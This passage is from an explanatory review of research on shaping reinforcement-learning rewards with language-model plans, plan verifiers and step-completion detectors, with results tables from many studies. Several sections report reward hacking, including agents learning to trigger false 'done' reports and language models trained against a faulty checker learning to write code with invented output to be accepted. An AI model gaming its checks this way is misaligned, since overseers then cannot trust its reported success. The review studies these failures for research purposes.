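pt ÷ [pt + (1 − p)f]

Take a model that gets a quarter of its plans right:

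| Checker | Accepts correct plans | Accepts wrong plans | Accepted plan is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Good but fallible | 90% | 10% | 75% |
| Lenient | 90% | 60% | 33% |
| No better than chance | 60% | 60% | 25% |

A fallible checker can still be useful if it accepts correct plans much more often than wrong ones. With a perfect checker, this model needs four attempts on average. But if p is zero, even a perfect checker will reject every plan. Bhambri and colleagues' verifier reliably rejected actions that broke its rules, but it was a weaker test of complete plans. It accepted plans that followed the rules but didn't reach the goal, so its f for complete plans was well above zero.

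Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had the models that acted in the simulator check their own actions, using a second call to the same model to review each action before the simulator carried it out. This critic read the same history and couldn't look up the state. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 40% to 35%, GPT-4o-mini's from 7.5% to zero and Flash-Lite's from 12.5% to 10%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed at 32.5%. With only 40 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, but no model's success rate rose with the critic. Forbidden actions ended 66% of the attempts with the critic and 67% without it. The critic mainly used up the call budget, raising the share of attempts that ran out of calls from 0.6% to 15%.

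They recommend an outside program that blocks forbidden actions before the agent takes them, but leave open whether the agents would then recover. Bhambri and colleagues' loop works this way, and it reached the goal at least once for eight of the twelve pairs of model and task.

### A critic with better information

Fan and colleagues' Crafter system is the best evidence here for using a language model as a critic. While a reinforcement learning agent plays, the system writes a plan of three subgoals every 100 steps, or sooner if the agent finishes the previous plan. One small language model, Qwen3-8B, fills three roles. An "actor" proposes three candidate plans. A "critic" checks them against the agent's situation and the subgoals' requirements, ranks them and decides whether the best one needs changes. If it does, a "refiner" writes the final plan.

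They removed parts of the system and compared the agents after a million steps. The score combines the success rates for all 22 achievements in a way that rewards progress on rare ones:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 17.6 |
| Refiner rewrites every plan | 16.7 |
| One model writes the plan directly | 15.4 |
| Critic chooses a plan, no refiner | 15.3 |
| No subgoal graph | 14.8 |
| Random choice among the three candidates | 14.0 |
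| Refiner without a critic | 13.9 |

The standard deviations are between 1.1 and 1.5, so the smaller differences could be chance. Removing the critic lowered the score by 3.7 points, to below that of a single model with no review. This fits the earlier finding that a model can make its plans worse by revising them without reliable feedback. But a critic that only chose among the candidates did no better than the single model, so the gain came from combining specific criticism with a rewrite.

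The critic also had outside help from the subgoal graph, which shows what each subgoal requires. An ordinary program that compares these requirements with the player's inventory could have avoided some of the critic's mistakes, but Fan and colleagues didn't test one. In one of their examples, the critic objects that the player can't defeat a zombie without a sword, and adds in the same sentence that the sword is already in the inventory. It then gives the top rank to a plan after calling two of its steps infeasible, and decides that the plan needs no changes.

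When the refiner rewrote every plan, it sometimes damaged good ones, a problem that Fan and colleagues call over-refinement. In one case, the critic's top-ranked plan was to place a table, collect stone and make a stone pickaxe, and the critic had checked that the player could do all three. It had rejected another plan (collect stone, place a furnace, make a stone pickaxe) because that plan left out the table needed to make the pickaxe. The refiner's output described the good plan as meeting every requirement, but then gave the rejected plan as the final answer.

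In the full system, the critic must answer yes or no when asked whether the best plan needs changes. If the answer is no, the program uses the plan as it is. This simple rule helps protect good plans from needless changes, and it would work with any verifier that tests whole plans.

### What newer models can do

The success rates from 2024 are out of date. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (July 2025) compared nine language models with the classical planner Fast Downward and found that the models still needed a planner alongside them for consistent results. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reached a different conclusion with stronger models, including some released in 2026.

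A test of language models and classical planners used 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition. These tasks are far harder than any in Bhambri and colleagues' experiments. Some Blocksworld tasks have hundreds of blocks and need more than a thousand steps. Each language model received the PDDL files and wrote the entire plan without tools, and a separate program checked whether each plan reached the goal. Classical planners had 30 minutes per task.

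Corrêa and colleagues also replaced all the names in the files with random strings. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but it prevents a language model from guessing what an action does from its name.

| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

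GPT-3.5, the only model that solved DoorKey in Bhambri and colleagues' tests, solved none of these tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of them than the best classical planner did. It did nearly as well without meaningful names, so it wasn't just relying on what the words usually mean. Several of the models' valid plans have more than 200 steps. By comparison, Household needs four steps under the rules in its file, Mario five and Minecraft seven. A current model should rarely need a verifier to put so few subgoals in an order the file permits.

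Action-level plans may still be harder. Of the eight domains, Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a grid, is the most similar to DoorKey. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, while the best classical planner solved 22. These puzzles are much harder than DoorKey, so the low score doesn't mean that the model would fail there. But the model's planning ability still varies a lot between domains, since it solved all 45 tasks in Spanner.

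Even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, so long or intricate plans are still worth checking. The language models also used orders of magnitude more energy than the classical planners, which ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds. For reward shaping, the extra energy use matters more if the system needs a new plan every 100 steps than if it uses one plan for a whole training run.

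These tests only measure whether a plan follows the file the model received, so a current model could still produce a bad plan from a faulty file like the one for Household.

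## How does the agent know that a step is done?

Even with a perfect plan, the agent gets no shaping reward until a completion detector registers that a step is finished. In DoorKey, if the detector never registers that the agent has picked up the key or opened the door, the agent has only the sparse reward to learn from. If it registers the pickup while the agent is still standing next to the key, the agent gets the shaping reward for the wrong action.

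Most detectors answer yes or no, but some systems replace that answer with a number for how far the agent has got.

### What detectors cost and where they fail

| Detector | What it needs | Cost during training | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game events or symbolic facts | Access to the game's internal state | Almost none | No event matches the subgoal, or the rule forgets a case |
| Trained classifier | Labelled examples | Small | Repeats the mistakes in its labels |
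| Language or vision model as judge | A prompt and a description or image | Up to one call per step | Reports success too easily |
| Graded progress | A formula or a trained model | Small once built | Rises without real progress, or stays flat despite it |

In DoorKey, a program can look up whether the agent is carrying the key. The difficulty is connecting the plan's wording to the right lookup. Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, had GPT-4o write both the plan and the Python functions that detect its steps, so the two use the same names. For DoorKey, the model's drafts were correct after three rounds of self-criticism, and agents with the plan earned more reward than agents without it, in both fixed and changing rooms. In a similar task, the first draft didn't cover the case where the agent drops the key after picking it up, and a person had to point this out.

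A robot with a camera has no internal game state to look up. In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) had a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, label stored images with facts such as "the drawer is open". They then trained a small network on these labels, because querying the large model at every step would be impractical. In a simple grid world, 94.5% of the large model's positive labels were right, and the small network's were almost perfect. In a robot scene, only 42.8% of the large model's "window fully open" labels were right. The window was open in 36.1% of the images, so the label carried little information. The small network did no better, with 41.4% of its labels right. Training on many examples can average out scattered mistakes but doesn't correct consistent ones.

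A model that judges completion directly needs no labelled examples, but it tends to accept failed attempts as successes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a vision-language detector with a false-positive rate of 26.1% on clips of a robot moving a can. Tuning its instructions on three demonstrations lowered the rate to 0% on those clips, but the detector then recognised only 68.8% of the real successes. In *VLAW* (2026), researchers counted a robot's attempt as successful only if the model gave the answer "yes" a probability above 0.8, which removed many false successes.

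Models built for robots can score unfinished steps too high and finished steps too low. *RoboReward* (2026) shows Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 giving full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel, and two out of five to one that had pulled a drawer open.

### A pilot in which the detector never fired

Hounwanou and colleagues first tested their planner without any training. They wrote correct subgoals for 20 MiniGrid tasks, about 3.6 per task, and asked Qwen-2.5 14B, a language model they ran locally, for plans. Its plans covered 54.8% of the correct subgoals in order. The plans averaged eight subgoals, of which 5.3 matched nothing in the correct list.

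These figures come from a rough comparison of words, so they reflect wording as well as planning. The audit counted a planned subgoal as a match if it contained at least half of the correct subgoal's content words. By this rule, "walk past the key" matches "pick up the key", but "collect the yellow object" doesn't.

Wording also decided the outcome of the training pilot. Hounwanou and colleagues trained PPO in the six-by-six DoorKey room, with and without the language model's plans, using three random seeds and 30,000 steps per run. The agent with plans received the current subgoal as an extra input, and the language model wrote a new plan every 1,000 steps. The detector looked for phrases such as "pick up", "unlock the door" and "go to the goal", and then checked for the matching game event. But the plans contained lines such as "Move down to reach the wall". The detector detected no completed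 subgoals in any of the three runs, so the agent never advanced past the first line of a plan.

| Agent | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 28.1% | 4.8% to 65.2% |
| PPO with the plan as input | 9.3% | 0% to 14.3% |

The intervals overlap, and one unusually good run accounts for much of plain PPO's lead. The success rates cover only the last quarter of each run, about 22 episodes of roughly 340 steps each. Hounwanou and colleagues note that PPO typically needs about 500,000 steps to master this room, so neither agent had much chance to learn.

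Most importantly, they had switched shaping off. Computing the progress scores would have required about two language model calls per step, or 60,000 per run, which they estimated would take weeks without a graphics processor. The pilot therefore tests only the link between the plan and the agent. With shaping on, the stuck subgoal could have done more harm, because the progress score would have kept rewarding the agent for approaching the wall.

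A program could have found the mismatch before training by rejecting every subgoal that contained none of the detector's phrases. The planning prompt asked for short English commands but didn't list those phrases. Bhambri and colleagues' subgoal plans avoid the problem because each step changes named facts in the PDDL file. Hounwanou and colleagues suggest using a classifier or a language model as the detector instead. That could get the agent past the first subgoal, but the agent would also have to complete the surplus subgoals, such as turning to face a wall.

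### Why a false "done" and a missed "done" do different harm

A missed "done" withholds a reward that the agent has earned. If the subgoal is a lasting fact, such as holding the key, the detector can still detect it at the next time step. A detector that misses one time in five at random will miss five times in a row only once in about 3,000 cases. Misses have lasting effects when the subgoal is a momentary event, or when the detector fails in the same way every time, as in the pilot.

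Repeated checks make a false "done" more likely. Suppose the detector wrongly reports that the agent has the key at 1% of time steps, independently each time. Over 340 time steps, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99³⁴⁰, or about 97%. After a false report, the system moves on to the door even though the agent has no key. If false reports depend on something the agent can control, such as where it stands, the agent can learn to cause them, which may be much easier than getting the key.

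Potential-based shaping limits this damage, as long as the program stores the detector's reports as part of the state. The agent has no such protection if it keeps a bonus for each report, or if the detector also supplies the task's own reward.

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed how much a poor detector can hurt performance even when the plan is right. They gave agents step-by-step instructions written by experts for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a long MiniGrid task and Crafter. A vision-language model turned each instruction and the agent's behaviour into lists of numbers, and the agent received more reward the more similar the lists were.

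| Rewards added to PPO | Montezuma | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Bonus for unfamiliar states | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity to the instruction | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity with a correction (BiMI) | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| BiMI and bonus for unfamiliar states | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Agents given similarity rewards did worse in all three tasks than agents given no added rewards. Huang and colleagues found that the similarity stayed high when they reversed a recording, negated the instruction, swapped two steps or cut one off. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected rewards for falling off cliffs.

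They also compared the two kinds of error using an artificial detector. In one version, they removed a percentage of the correct rewards. In the other, they kept all the correct rewards and added a false one-off reward of 0.1 across the same percentage of the map. The false rewards lowered the final score more, which supports the idea that false positives do more harm. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the same percentage covers many more places on the map than subgoals.

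Their correction, BiMI, pays at most once per instruction, and only if the similarity exceeds a high threshold:

reward = max(1 − p, 0)

where p is how often the detector reported that instruction as complete under the previous policy. A report that appears at 40% of steps is therefore worth only 0.6. BiMI tripled the MiniGrid score, but in Crafter every version with similarity rewards remained worse than plain PPO.

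Later work suggests that a checker's average error rate is a poor guide to how it will affect training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic with a checker designed to make mistakes. Random errors mostly delayed learning, as did rejecting every correct answer in a certain format. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write code with invented output, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero. When the accepted word was "Certainly", they only stopped improving too early. Training could collapse even if the checker rarely accepted wrong answers at the start, because the models learned to produce the wrong answers it accepted.

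Robots can exploit a detector in the same way. In an experiment in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, training against a learned reward model raised task success by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised the rate of handling the wrong object by 10.9 points. With the simulator's own success signal, wrong-object failures rose by only 1.6 points. In another case, an agent built its own detector and calibrated it on 16 episodes, but 91% of the 699 successes the detector later registered were false.

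A very strict detector can also prevent learning. *SOLE-R1* (2026) describes a model that rates a robot's progress from video and gives low ratings when it is unsure. This makes the model harder to exploit, but the robot gets no credit for near misses that it needs to build on.

### Keeping track of doubt

A program can treat each report from the detector as uncertain evidence instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. Parac and Ardon's system keeps a probability for each stage of the plan and updates them after every report, using the detector's known error rates. The reward depends on how much the expected progress changes, so a doubtful report that a step is done earns little reward.

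Their detector for the open drawer recognised 90% of open drawers, and its other figures imply that it also reported about a third of closed drawers as open. Suppose the drawer has a 0.5% chance of opening at any step. After one report that it is open, the probability that it actually is open is only 1.4%, and it takes five such reports in a row to raise the probability above one half. This assumes that the errors are independent, because if the detector misreads the same view each time, repeated reports add no evidence.

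The system also uses physical rules, such as that a locked drawer can't open. These rules turned out to be essential. The table shows success rates in the robot scene, averaged over five seeds:

| Task | Accept every report | Probabilities only | Probabilities and rules | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
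| Put cube in drawer, open window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Using probabilities alone was no better than accepting every report. Even the full method reached only 0.53 on closing and locking, the only task that depends on recognising a closed drawer and window. Experts wrote the plans for all these runs, so the gap between 0.53 and 0.97 comes from detection alone. The method also needs a small set of correctly labelled recordings to measure the detector's error rates.

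### Progress scores written as code

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* introduces PRM4RL, in which GPT-4o writes the plan, the detector and a progress score as one Python program. The program works out the current subtask from the robot's state and adds the progress within that subtask, from 0 to 1:

Φ(s) = number of completed subtasks + progress on the current one

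A robot that is halfway through its second subtask therefore has a potential of 1.5. If the robot drops an object, the potential falls without any special rule. The agent gets the usual potential-based reward plus a bonus for success, and training needs no further calls to the language model.

In tests on simulated robot arms with five seeds per task, PRM4RL succeeded nearly 100% of the time on two of the hardest tasks, picking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright. The comparison methods stayed below 15% on both. When the reward was the progress score itself, instead of the change in that score, the agent's total reward kept rising while its success rate fell. An agent can collect such a reward at every step by staying close to finishing the task without completing it.

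Code can still contain bad progress scores. The example program that the paper prints, for moving an object to a goal, has several faults:

- While the robot should be grasping the object, progress depends on the height of the gripper, so raising an empty gripper counts as progress.
- Once the object is off the table, the program divides its distance from the goal by its distance from where it started. If the robot has lifted it by 1 cm and the goal is 30 cm away, the potential is 2 + 1 − 30 = −27.
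- When the object reaches the goal, the potential drops from nearly 3 to 1, although the prompt's own rule would make it 4.

The robot would thus get a shaping reward of about −28 for lifting the object correctly and about −2 for reaching the goal. If the potential stays bounded, policy invariance can keep these faults from changing the best policy, but with the second fault the potential has no lower limit as the lift gets smaller. Either way, such large penalties could keep a learner from finding the right actions. Printing the potential along one successful run would show the last two faults before training.

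### Progress scores learned from images

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, don't use a plan at all. They show a small vision-language model two images from the agent's experience and ask which is closer to the goal. A neural network learns a score r(s) from many such answers, and the potential is

Φ(s) = 0.9 × 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−r(s)))

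with a value of 0 in terminal states. The potential stays below the goal reward of 1, so reaching the goal still gives a positive reward. Training alternates between collecting images, asking for more comparisons and improving the agent. Whenever the potential changes, the program recomputes the shaping rewards in all stored records.

The model was often wrong, with accuracy ranging from 47.7% to 75.3% on seven robot tasks. Always choosing the same position would score 49.5%. On the four tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time. This bias does less harm than the low accuracy suggests, because the program shows the images in random order. If a model picks the second image regardless in 90% of cases and answers correctly in the other 10%, its accuracy is only 55%, but the biased answers favour neither image on average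 and the rest favour the correct one.

Müller and Kudenko compared learning curves over five runs per task. Their potential sped up learning relative to the sparse reward, and in a button-pressing task it beat a reward designed by people. It helped only slightly on opening a drawer and a door, where the answers were no better than chance. They also tried adding a learned preference score directly to the sparse reward instead of using the score as a potential. This worked about as well on two tasks but led to worse policies on three others.

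To test the effect of errors, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate, and trained 20 agents at each rate on the door task. Learning became clearly faster once 60% of the answers were right. With mostly wrong answers, the agents started out slower than the sparse-reward agents. They still learned the task, even when every answer was wrong, and eventually did better than the sparse-reward agents. Müller and Kudenko suspect that even misguided shaping made the agents explore more, which matters in a task where many sparse-reward agents never reach the goal.

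A score based on single images can't detect a step that leaves no visible trace. Parac and Ardon tested this with the task "reach a triangle, then a circle", where the picture doesn't show whether the agent has already visited the triangle. They asked a vision-language model to rate progress in shuffled frames from successful runs. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with the frames' true order. The correlation rose to 0.99 when they first used a detector to split each run at the triangle and had the two parts rated separately.

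## Do partial or unchecked plans still speed up learning?

After testing how well language models plan, Bhambri and colleagues used the plans to train agents. They trained PPO and A2C agents on the three short tasks (DoorKey, LavaGap and Empty-Random) with rewards from action-level plans, and Q-learning agents on the longer tasks (Household, Mario and Minecraft) with rewards from subgoal plans. They ran each setting five times, for a million steps per run on the short tasks and up to five million on the longer ones. For comparison, they trained other agents on the sparse reward alone.

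### Partial and complete plans

On each short task, some agents trained with a partial plan and others with one of three complete plans. The complete plans sped up learning most in DoorKey, less in LavaGap, and hardly at all in Empty-Random. Empty-Random is an empty five-by-five room with only nine cells to walk on, so an agent soon finds the goal by chance and a plan can't save it much time. In LavaGap, stepping onto the lava ends the episode, and Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the plan helps the agent learn sooner to avoid it.

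The complete plans didn't have to be efficient. GPT-3.5's plans for DoorKey averaged 15.2 actions, while the shortest solution to the printed room takes 11, so some probably contained detours.

Partial action-level plans did not help. On the longer tasks, the partial plans contained a single subgoal, out of five in Household and four in Mario and Minecraft. Agents with these plans earned higher returns and settled on a policy earlier than plain Q-learning agents, but agents with complete plans did much better. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that a partial plan is more useful if it consists of subgoals rather than elementary actions. They present the results as curves without a table, so readers can rank the methods but can't measure the differences reliably.

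The conclusion is plausible, since a subgoal is useful from any position, but the experiment changed the tasks, learning algorithms and shaping formulas as well as the type of plan. A cleaner test would use one task, such as DoorKey, and compare the subgoal "pick up key" with the first few actions of a route.

The two kinds of partial plan also differed in quality. Each partial subgoal plan contained one correct step towards the goal. The partial action-level plans came from language models that had tried and failed to write a whole solution, so they may have contained wrong moves as well as missing ones. The experiment therefore shows that a short but correct subgoal plan can help, but it gives little evidence about the effect of a plan that sends the agent to the wrong key.

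The experiment also did not isolate the effect of checking. The program that computes the rewards uses only a plan's content, so a verifier's approval does not change them. Claude Haiku's unchecked plans reached every subgoal in all three longer tasks, so an agent would have learned just as well from them as from verified plans with the same steps. The curves measure how much a complete plan helps learning compared with a partial one.

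### A change in exploration

The rewards may not account for the whole gain on the longer tasks. The Q-learning agent takes a random action with probability ε, which starts at 1 and falls to 0.05 during training. Bhambri and colleagues also multiply ε by 0.995 whenever the agent reaches a planned subgoal, and by 0.95 when it reaches the goal. By this rule alone, an agent that reaches one planned subgoal per episode would bring ε down to 0.05 after about 600 episodes, even if it never found the goal. With four subgoals per episode, it would take about 150. An agent without a plan doesn't get the subgoal reductions, so it explores at random for longer.

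This can matter a lot in a long task. Suppose an agent has learned the right action in each of 20 states in a row and has four actions to choose from. With ε at 0.5, it takes the right action 62.5% of the time and gets through all 20 states about once in 12,000 attempts. With ε at 0.1, it succeeds in 21% of attempts. A plan could therefore speed up learning just by making the agent use the actions it has already learned, but a wrong plan could end exploration too early in the same way. To separate the effect of exploration from that of the rewards, the researchers would have to train agents with the same exploration schedule and different rewards.

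### Advice with random gaps

Another way to study imperfect guidance is to start with good advice and damage it. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write advice as a program of if-then rules, such as "if the key is directly ahead, pick it up". These rules recommend an action wherever the agent is, unlike a fixed list of actions.

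The main test used UnlockPickup, a MiniGrid task in which the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door, puts the key down and picks up a box in the next room. The advice had eight rules, one for each skill. Kadkol and Wong replaced one or two skills at a time with random actions, choosing from five: finding the key, picking it up, walking to the door, opening it and finding the box. They trained DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, with five random seeds for each fault.

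| Skills replaced by random actions | Return of the advice on its own | Return of the agent that learned from it |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key, or opening the door | About 0.88 | Close to 0.9 within about 0.5 million steps |
| Walking to the door | About 0.56 | Similar, after a short delay |
| Finding the box | About 0.2 | Similar only near the end of training |
| Walking to the door and finding the box | – | Levelled off near 0.6, with large differences between runs |
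| No advice at all | – | Near zero throughout |

Most agents with two faults reached a high return after 1 to 1.5 million steps. The type of fault mattered more than the number, and agents were quickest to overcome pairs of faults that included opening the door or picking up the key.

Random actions can easily complete some skills that a plan leaves out. If the rule for picking up the key is missing, an agent that faces the key and chooses among seven actions at random needs seven tries on average to pick it up. If it turns away in the meantime, the intact rule for finding the key guides it back. But if the rule for finding the box is missing, the agent has to wander through the door and up to the box with nothing to guide it back when it strays.

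These faults are gaps in the advice, because a random action gives no useful direction but doesn't consistently lead the agent to the wrong place. The results are therefore closer to those for hand-written plans with missing steps than to those for plans with unreachable steps.

### Learning from the advice without copying it

Kadkol and Wong used the advice to set the agent's starting values. They recorded 200 episodes of the advice in action and trained a network to imitate it. The advice had access to the full state of the room, while the imitation had only the agent's limited view. They then ran the imitation for another 200 episodes, recorded the return that followed each observation, and trained a second network to predict it. DQN started with this prediction as its estimate for every action:

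Q(o, a) = V(o)

where o is the observation, a is any action and V(o) is the predicted return. The agent starts out with no preference between turning left and turning right, but its estimates are higher for situations from which the imitation tended to succeed.

This method resembles shaping. By Wiewiora's equivalence, V acts as the potential, but only approximately, because DQN uses a neural network instead of a table.

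If a plan begins with a useless step, a potential based on that plan still rises when the agent completes the step. V, however, rises only if the imitation earned more from there on, so the 200 episodes of imitation in effect tested the advice before DQN used it. A fault in the advice therefore tends to make the starting values low and flat, without creating a false peak. That fits the results for the missing box search, where the agent learned slowly but eventually did much better than the advice.

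Copying the advice's actions worked less well. Kadkol and Wong first trained DQN on the actions from only the advice's successful episodes, then let it learn from its own experience. The agents started with high returns because they reproduced the advice, but their returns collapsed to near zero between 0.5 and 1 million steps. Kadkol and Wong explain that new experience overwrote the copied behaviour before the agents had learned to make up for the missing skill. By 2 million steps, agents with one fault had recovered to between 0.4 and 0.7. With random actions for both picking up the key and finding the box, the return reached only about 0.2.

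The agents that started from V did not collapse this way. They began near zero because they had no preference among actions, and on most single faults they reached about 0.9 within half a million steps.

The advice guided the agent's exploration as well as setting its starting values. At the start of training, the agent followed the advice a quarter of the time, acted at random a quarter of the time, and otherwise took the action it rated best. The share of actions that followed the advice fell to one in 40 over the first fifth of training and stayed there. The agents that copied actions had the same guidance and still collapsed, so the choice of starting values clearly mattered. But the experiment had no agent with guided exploration and ordinary starting values, so it can't show how much of the speed came from each.

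Kadkol and Wong also checked the advice. They watched each program run, and if it failed or behaved oddly, they described the problem to the language model and asked for a correction. The number of corrections ranged from none for the simplest task to about six for the longest. The advice for UnlockPickup was optimal before they introduced the faults. Without corrections, some of the model's programs made agents with a limited view walk in circles or alternate between the same few actions.

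A smaller experiment by Kadkol and Wong comes closer to testing such flawed programs. They wrote three sets of rules by hand to imitate the range of quality they had seen from the language model, and used the copying method. The worst set reacted only to the cell directly ahead and ignored whether the agent was carrying anything, so the agent could try the door before fetching the key. The middle set put the steps in the right order but couldn't steer the agent towards objects, and the best set did both.

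In the two easier tasks, an empty room and a room where the agent only has to unlock a door, all three sets led to similar returns within a million training steps. In UnlockPickup, agents with the worst set of rules earned almost no return for the first half million steps and levelled off near 0.1. Agents with the other two sets started between 0.3 and 0.4 and kept improving. This suggests that correct order matters more in tasks with more steps, although the sets also differed in other ways.

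### Subgoals that name the wrong object

A false subgoal can do more harm than a missing one. *SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) tested this in TextCraft, a text version of Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials and crafts a requested item. A language model wrote a program that split recorded solutions into subgoals, such as having one birch log, then six birch planks, then a birch trapdoor. One small network, the manager, learned to propose subgoals, and another, the employee, learned to carry them out.

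Lu and colleagues then replaced some of the item names in the subgoals with other names. They drew the replacements once and used the same ones throughout training and testing.

| Subgoals | Subgoals achieved | Final items crafted |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | – | 58% |
| From the language model's program | – | 56% |
| Same, with 25% of item names replaced | 29% | 9% |
| Same, with all item names replaced | 5% | 2% |
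| None, agent pursues the final item directly | – | 28% |

With a quarter of the names wrong, the agent did much worse than with no subgoals. One reason is that errors add up. If a plan names three items and each has a 25% chance of being wrong, only 0.75³ = 42% of plans are free of errors. The subgoals also have to succeed one after another, and at a success rate of 29% each, two in a row succeed only about 8% of the time.

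Some of the language model's original subgoals were flawed. For example, the program required six birch planks at a point where the recorded solution had eight, and Lu and colleagues found it hard to see how some of the subgoals should guide the agent. Yet the agent scored only two percentage points lower with the original subgoals than with handwritten ones, so it could cope with odd or vague subgoals as long as they named the right things.

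Subgoals control the agent's behavior more in this system than they do in shaping. The employee works on whatever subgoal it receives and can't skip a false one to pursue the final item. An agent with potential-based rewards always has the task's own reward as well, so the sharp drop in TextCraft doesn't mean that a plan with 25% errors would do the same harm through shaping.

Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and colleagues (2024), in *Words as Beacons*, rewarded agents for reaching subgoals and found much less harm from errors. They asked three language models for subgoals on 1,000 levels of each of six MiniGrid tasks, and compared the answers with correct subgoals to measure each model's error rate. During training, a program generated the correct subgoals for every new level and replaced some of them with other objects at the measured rate. This spared them from querying a language model in every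 episode. The agent received a bonus for each subgoal:

bonus = 0.2 × (1 − steps taken ÷ steps allowed)

They kept the weight at 0.2 because the subgoals weren't always reliable, and a higher weight made the agent depend on them too much.

In one of the larger tasks, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and fetch a ball. Among the language models, all from 2024, Qwen named the right object for 95.9% of the subgoals, Llama for 93.2% and DeepSeek for only 76.2%. Yet agents trained with DeepSeek's error rate learned fastest, over five runs. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues suspect that the wrong objects were sometimes closer to the agent than the right ones, so the agent earned its first bonus sooner and learned early that following subgoals earns rewards. They didn't test this explanation.

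In the MiniGrid experiment, the program drew new errors for every level, so an agent with DeepSeek's error rate still received a correct subgoal about three times out of four and could learn from the average. In TextCraft, the errors stayed the same, so an agent never saw the right name for an item that Lu and colleagues had replaced. Experiments with faulty checkers similarly show that random errors mostly delay learning, while consistent ones can ruin it. Language models probably make both kinds of error, but a single plan that stays fixed for the whole training run repeats any mistake in every episode, as in TextCraft.

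Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues also removed parts of the guidance to see which mattered. When the agent saw the subgoals but got no bonus for reaching them, it failed to learn the harder tasks. When it got the bonuses without seeing the subgoals, it learned about as well as with both. An agent trained this way therefore doesn't need a language model to supply subgoals afterward.

### Unchecked subgoals and recorded data

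Gu and colleagues come closest to answering this question, because they used potential-based shaping with subgoals that nobody had corrected. They tested it on recorded attempts to steer a ball through two mazes. With rewards based on ChatGPT 5.0's subgoals, agents reached the goal in 68% of trials in the smaller maze and 55% in the larger one, compared with 24% and 17% for the same learning algorithm without shaping.

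In the larger maze, Gu and colleagues also tried subgoals from Grok 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max. Two of the four models, including ChatGPT 5.0, made mistakes because of the maze's dead ends, so the 55% came from a plan with mistakes. The subgoals were still mostly in the right order, and agents did well with all four plans. But the paper doesn't compare these plans with a fully correct one, so it isn't clear how much the mistakes affected performance. Gu and colleagues note in the conclusion of a longer version of the paper that their method can't correct subgoals that are partly wrong, which may limit it in more complex environments.

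Learning from recorded data also removes one of the main dangers of a bad plan. If an agent has to explore for itself, a subgoal in a dead end might keep it from finding the goal. Here, about half the recorded attempts in each maze already reached the goal, so such a subgoal could distort the agent's estimates but couldn't keep it from finding the goal.

Even so, the subgoals can help without shaping. Another agent in the larger maze learned to imitate the recorded actions and received the same subgoals as input. It succeeded in 58% of trials, slightly more often than the agent with shaping, although its average attempt was 26 steps longer. It succeeded in only 21% of trials in the smaller maze.

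### Hints the agent can ignore

If an agent can learn when to trust advice, errors in the advice might matter less. Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, gave a PPO agent hints as an extra input and left its rewards unchanged. Every five steps, Llama 3 70B read a text map of a BabyAI room and recommended the next action, which the agent could ignore.

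The researchers graded 30 of the hints by hand and found that 73% recommended the best action and 76% rested on a correct reading of the map. When the model read the map correctly, its reasoning was sound 84% of the time. With only 30 hints, the true share of best actions could easily be anywhere from 56% to 86%.

They also trained agents with perfect hints from BabyAI's own planner. The comparison shows what the model's mistakes cost:

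| Task | No hints | Llama's hints | Perfect hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a particular door | 74.2% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| Pick up an object described by its location | 17.2% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

Llama's hints provided about half the gain of perfect hints on the hardest task, but almost none of it on the door task (0.8 of a possible 22.2 points). An agent can learn how reliable the hints are on average, but it can't tell that a particular hint is wrong unless it already knows what to do.

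On the easiest task, agents with hints reached a 50% success rate after 120,000 frames, compared with 1.08 million for agents without hints. Both eventually mastered the task, so comparing only their final success rates would have hidden the benefit. On the door task, agents with hints reached 50% success only 1.2 times as fast.

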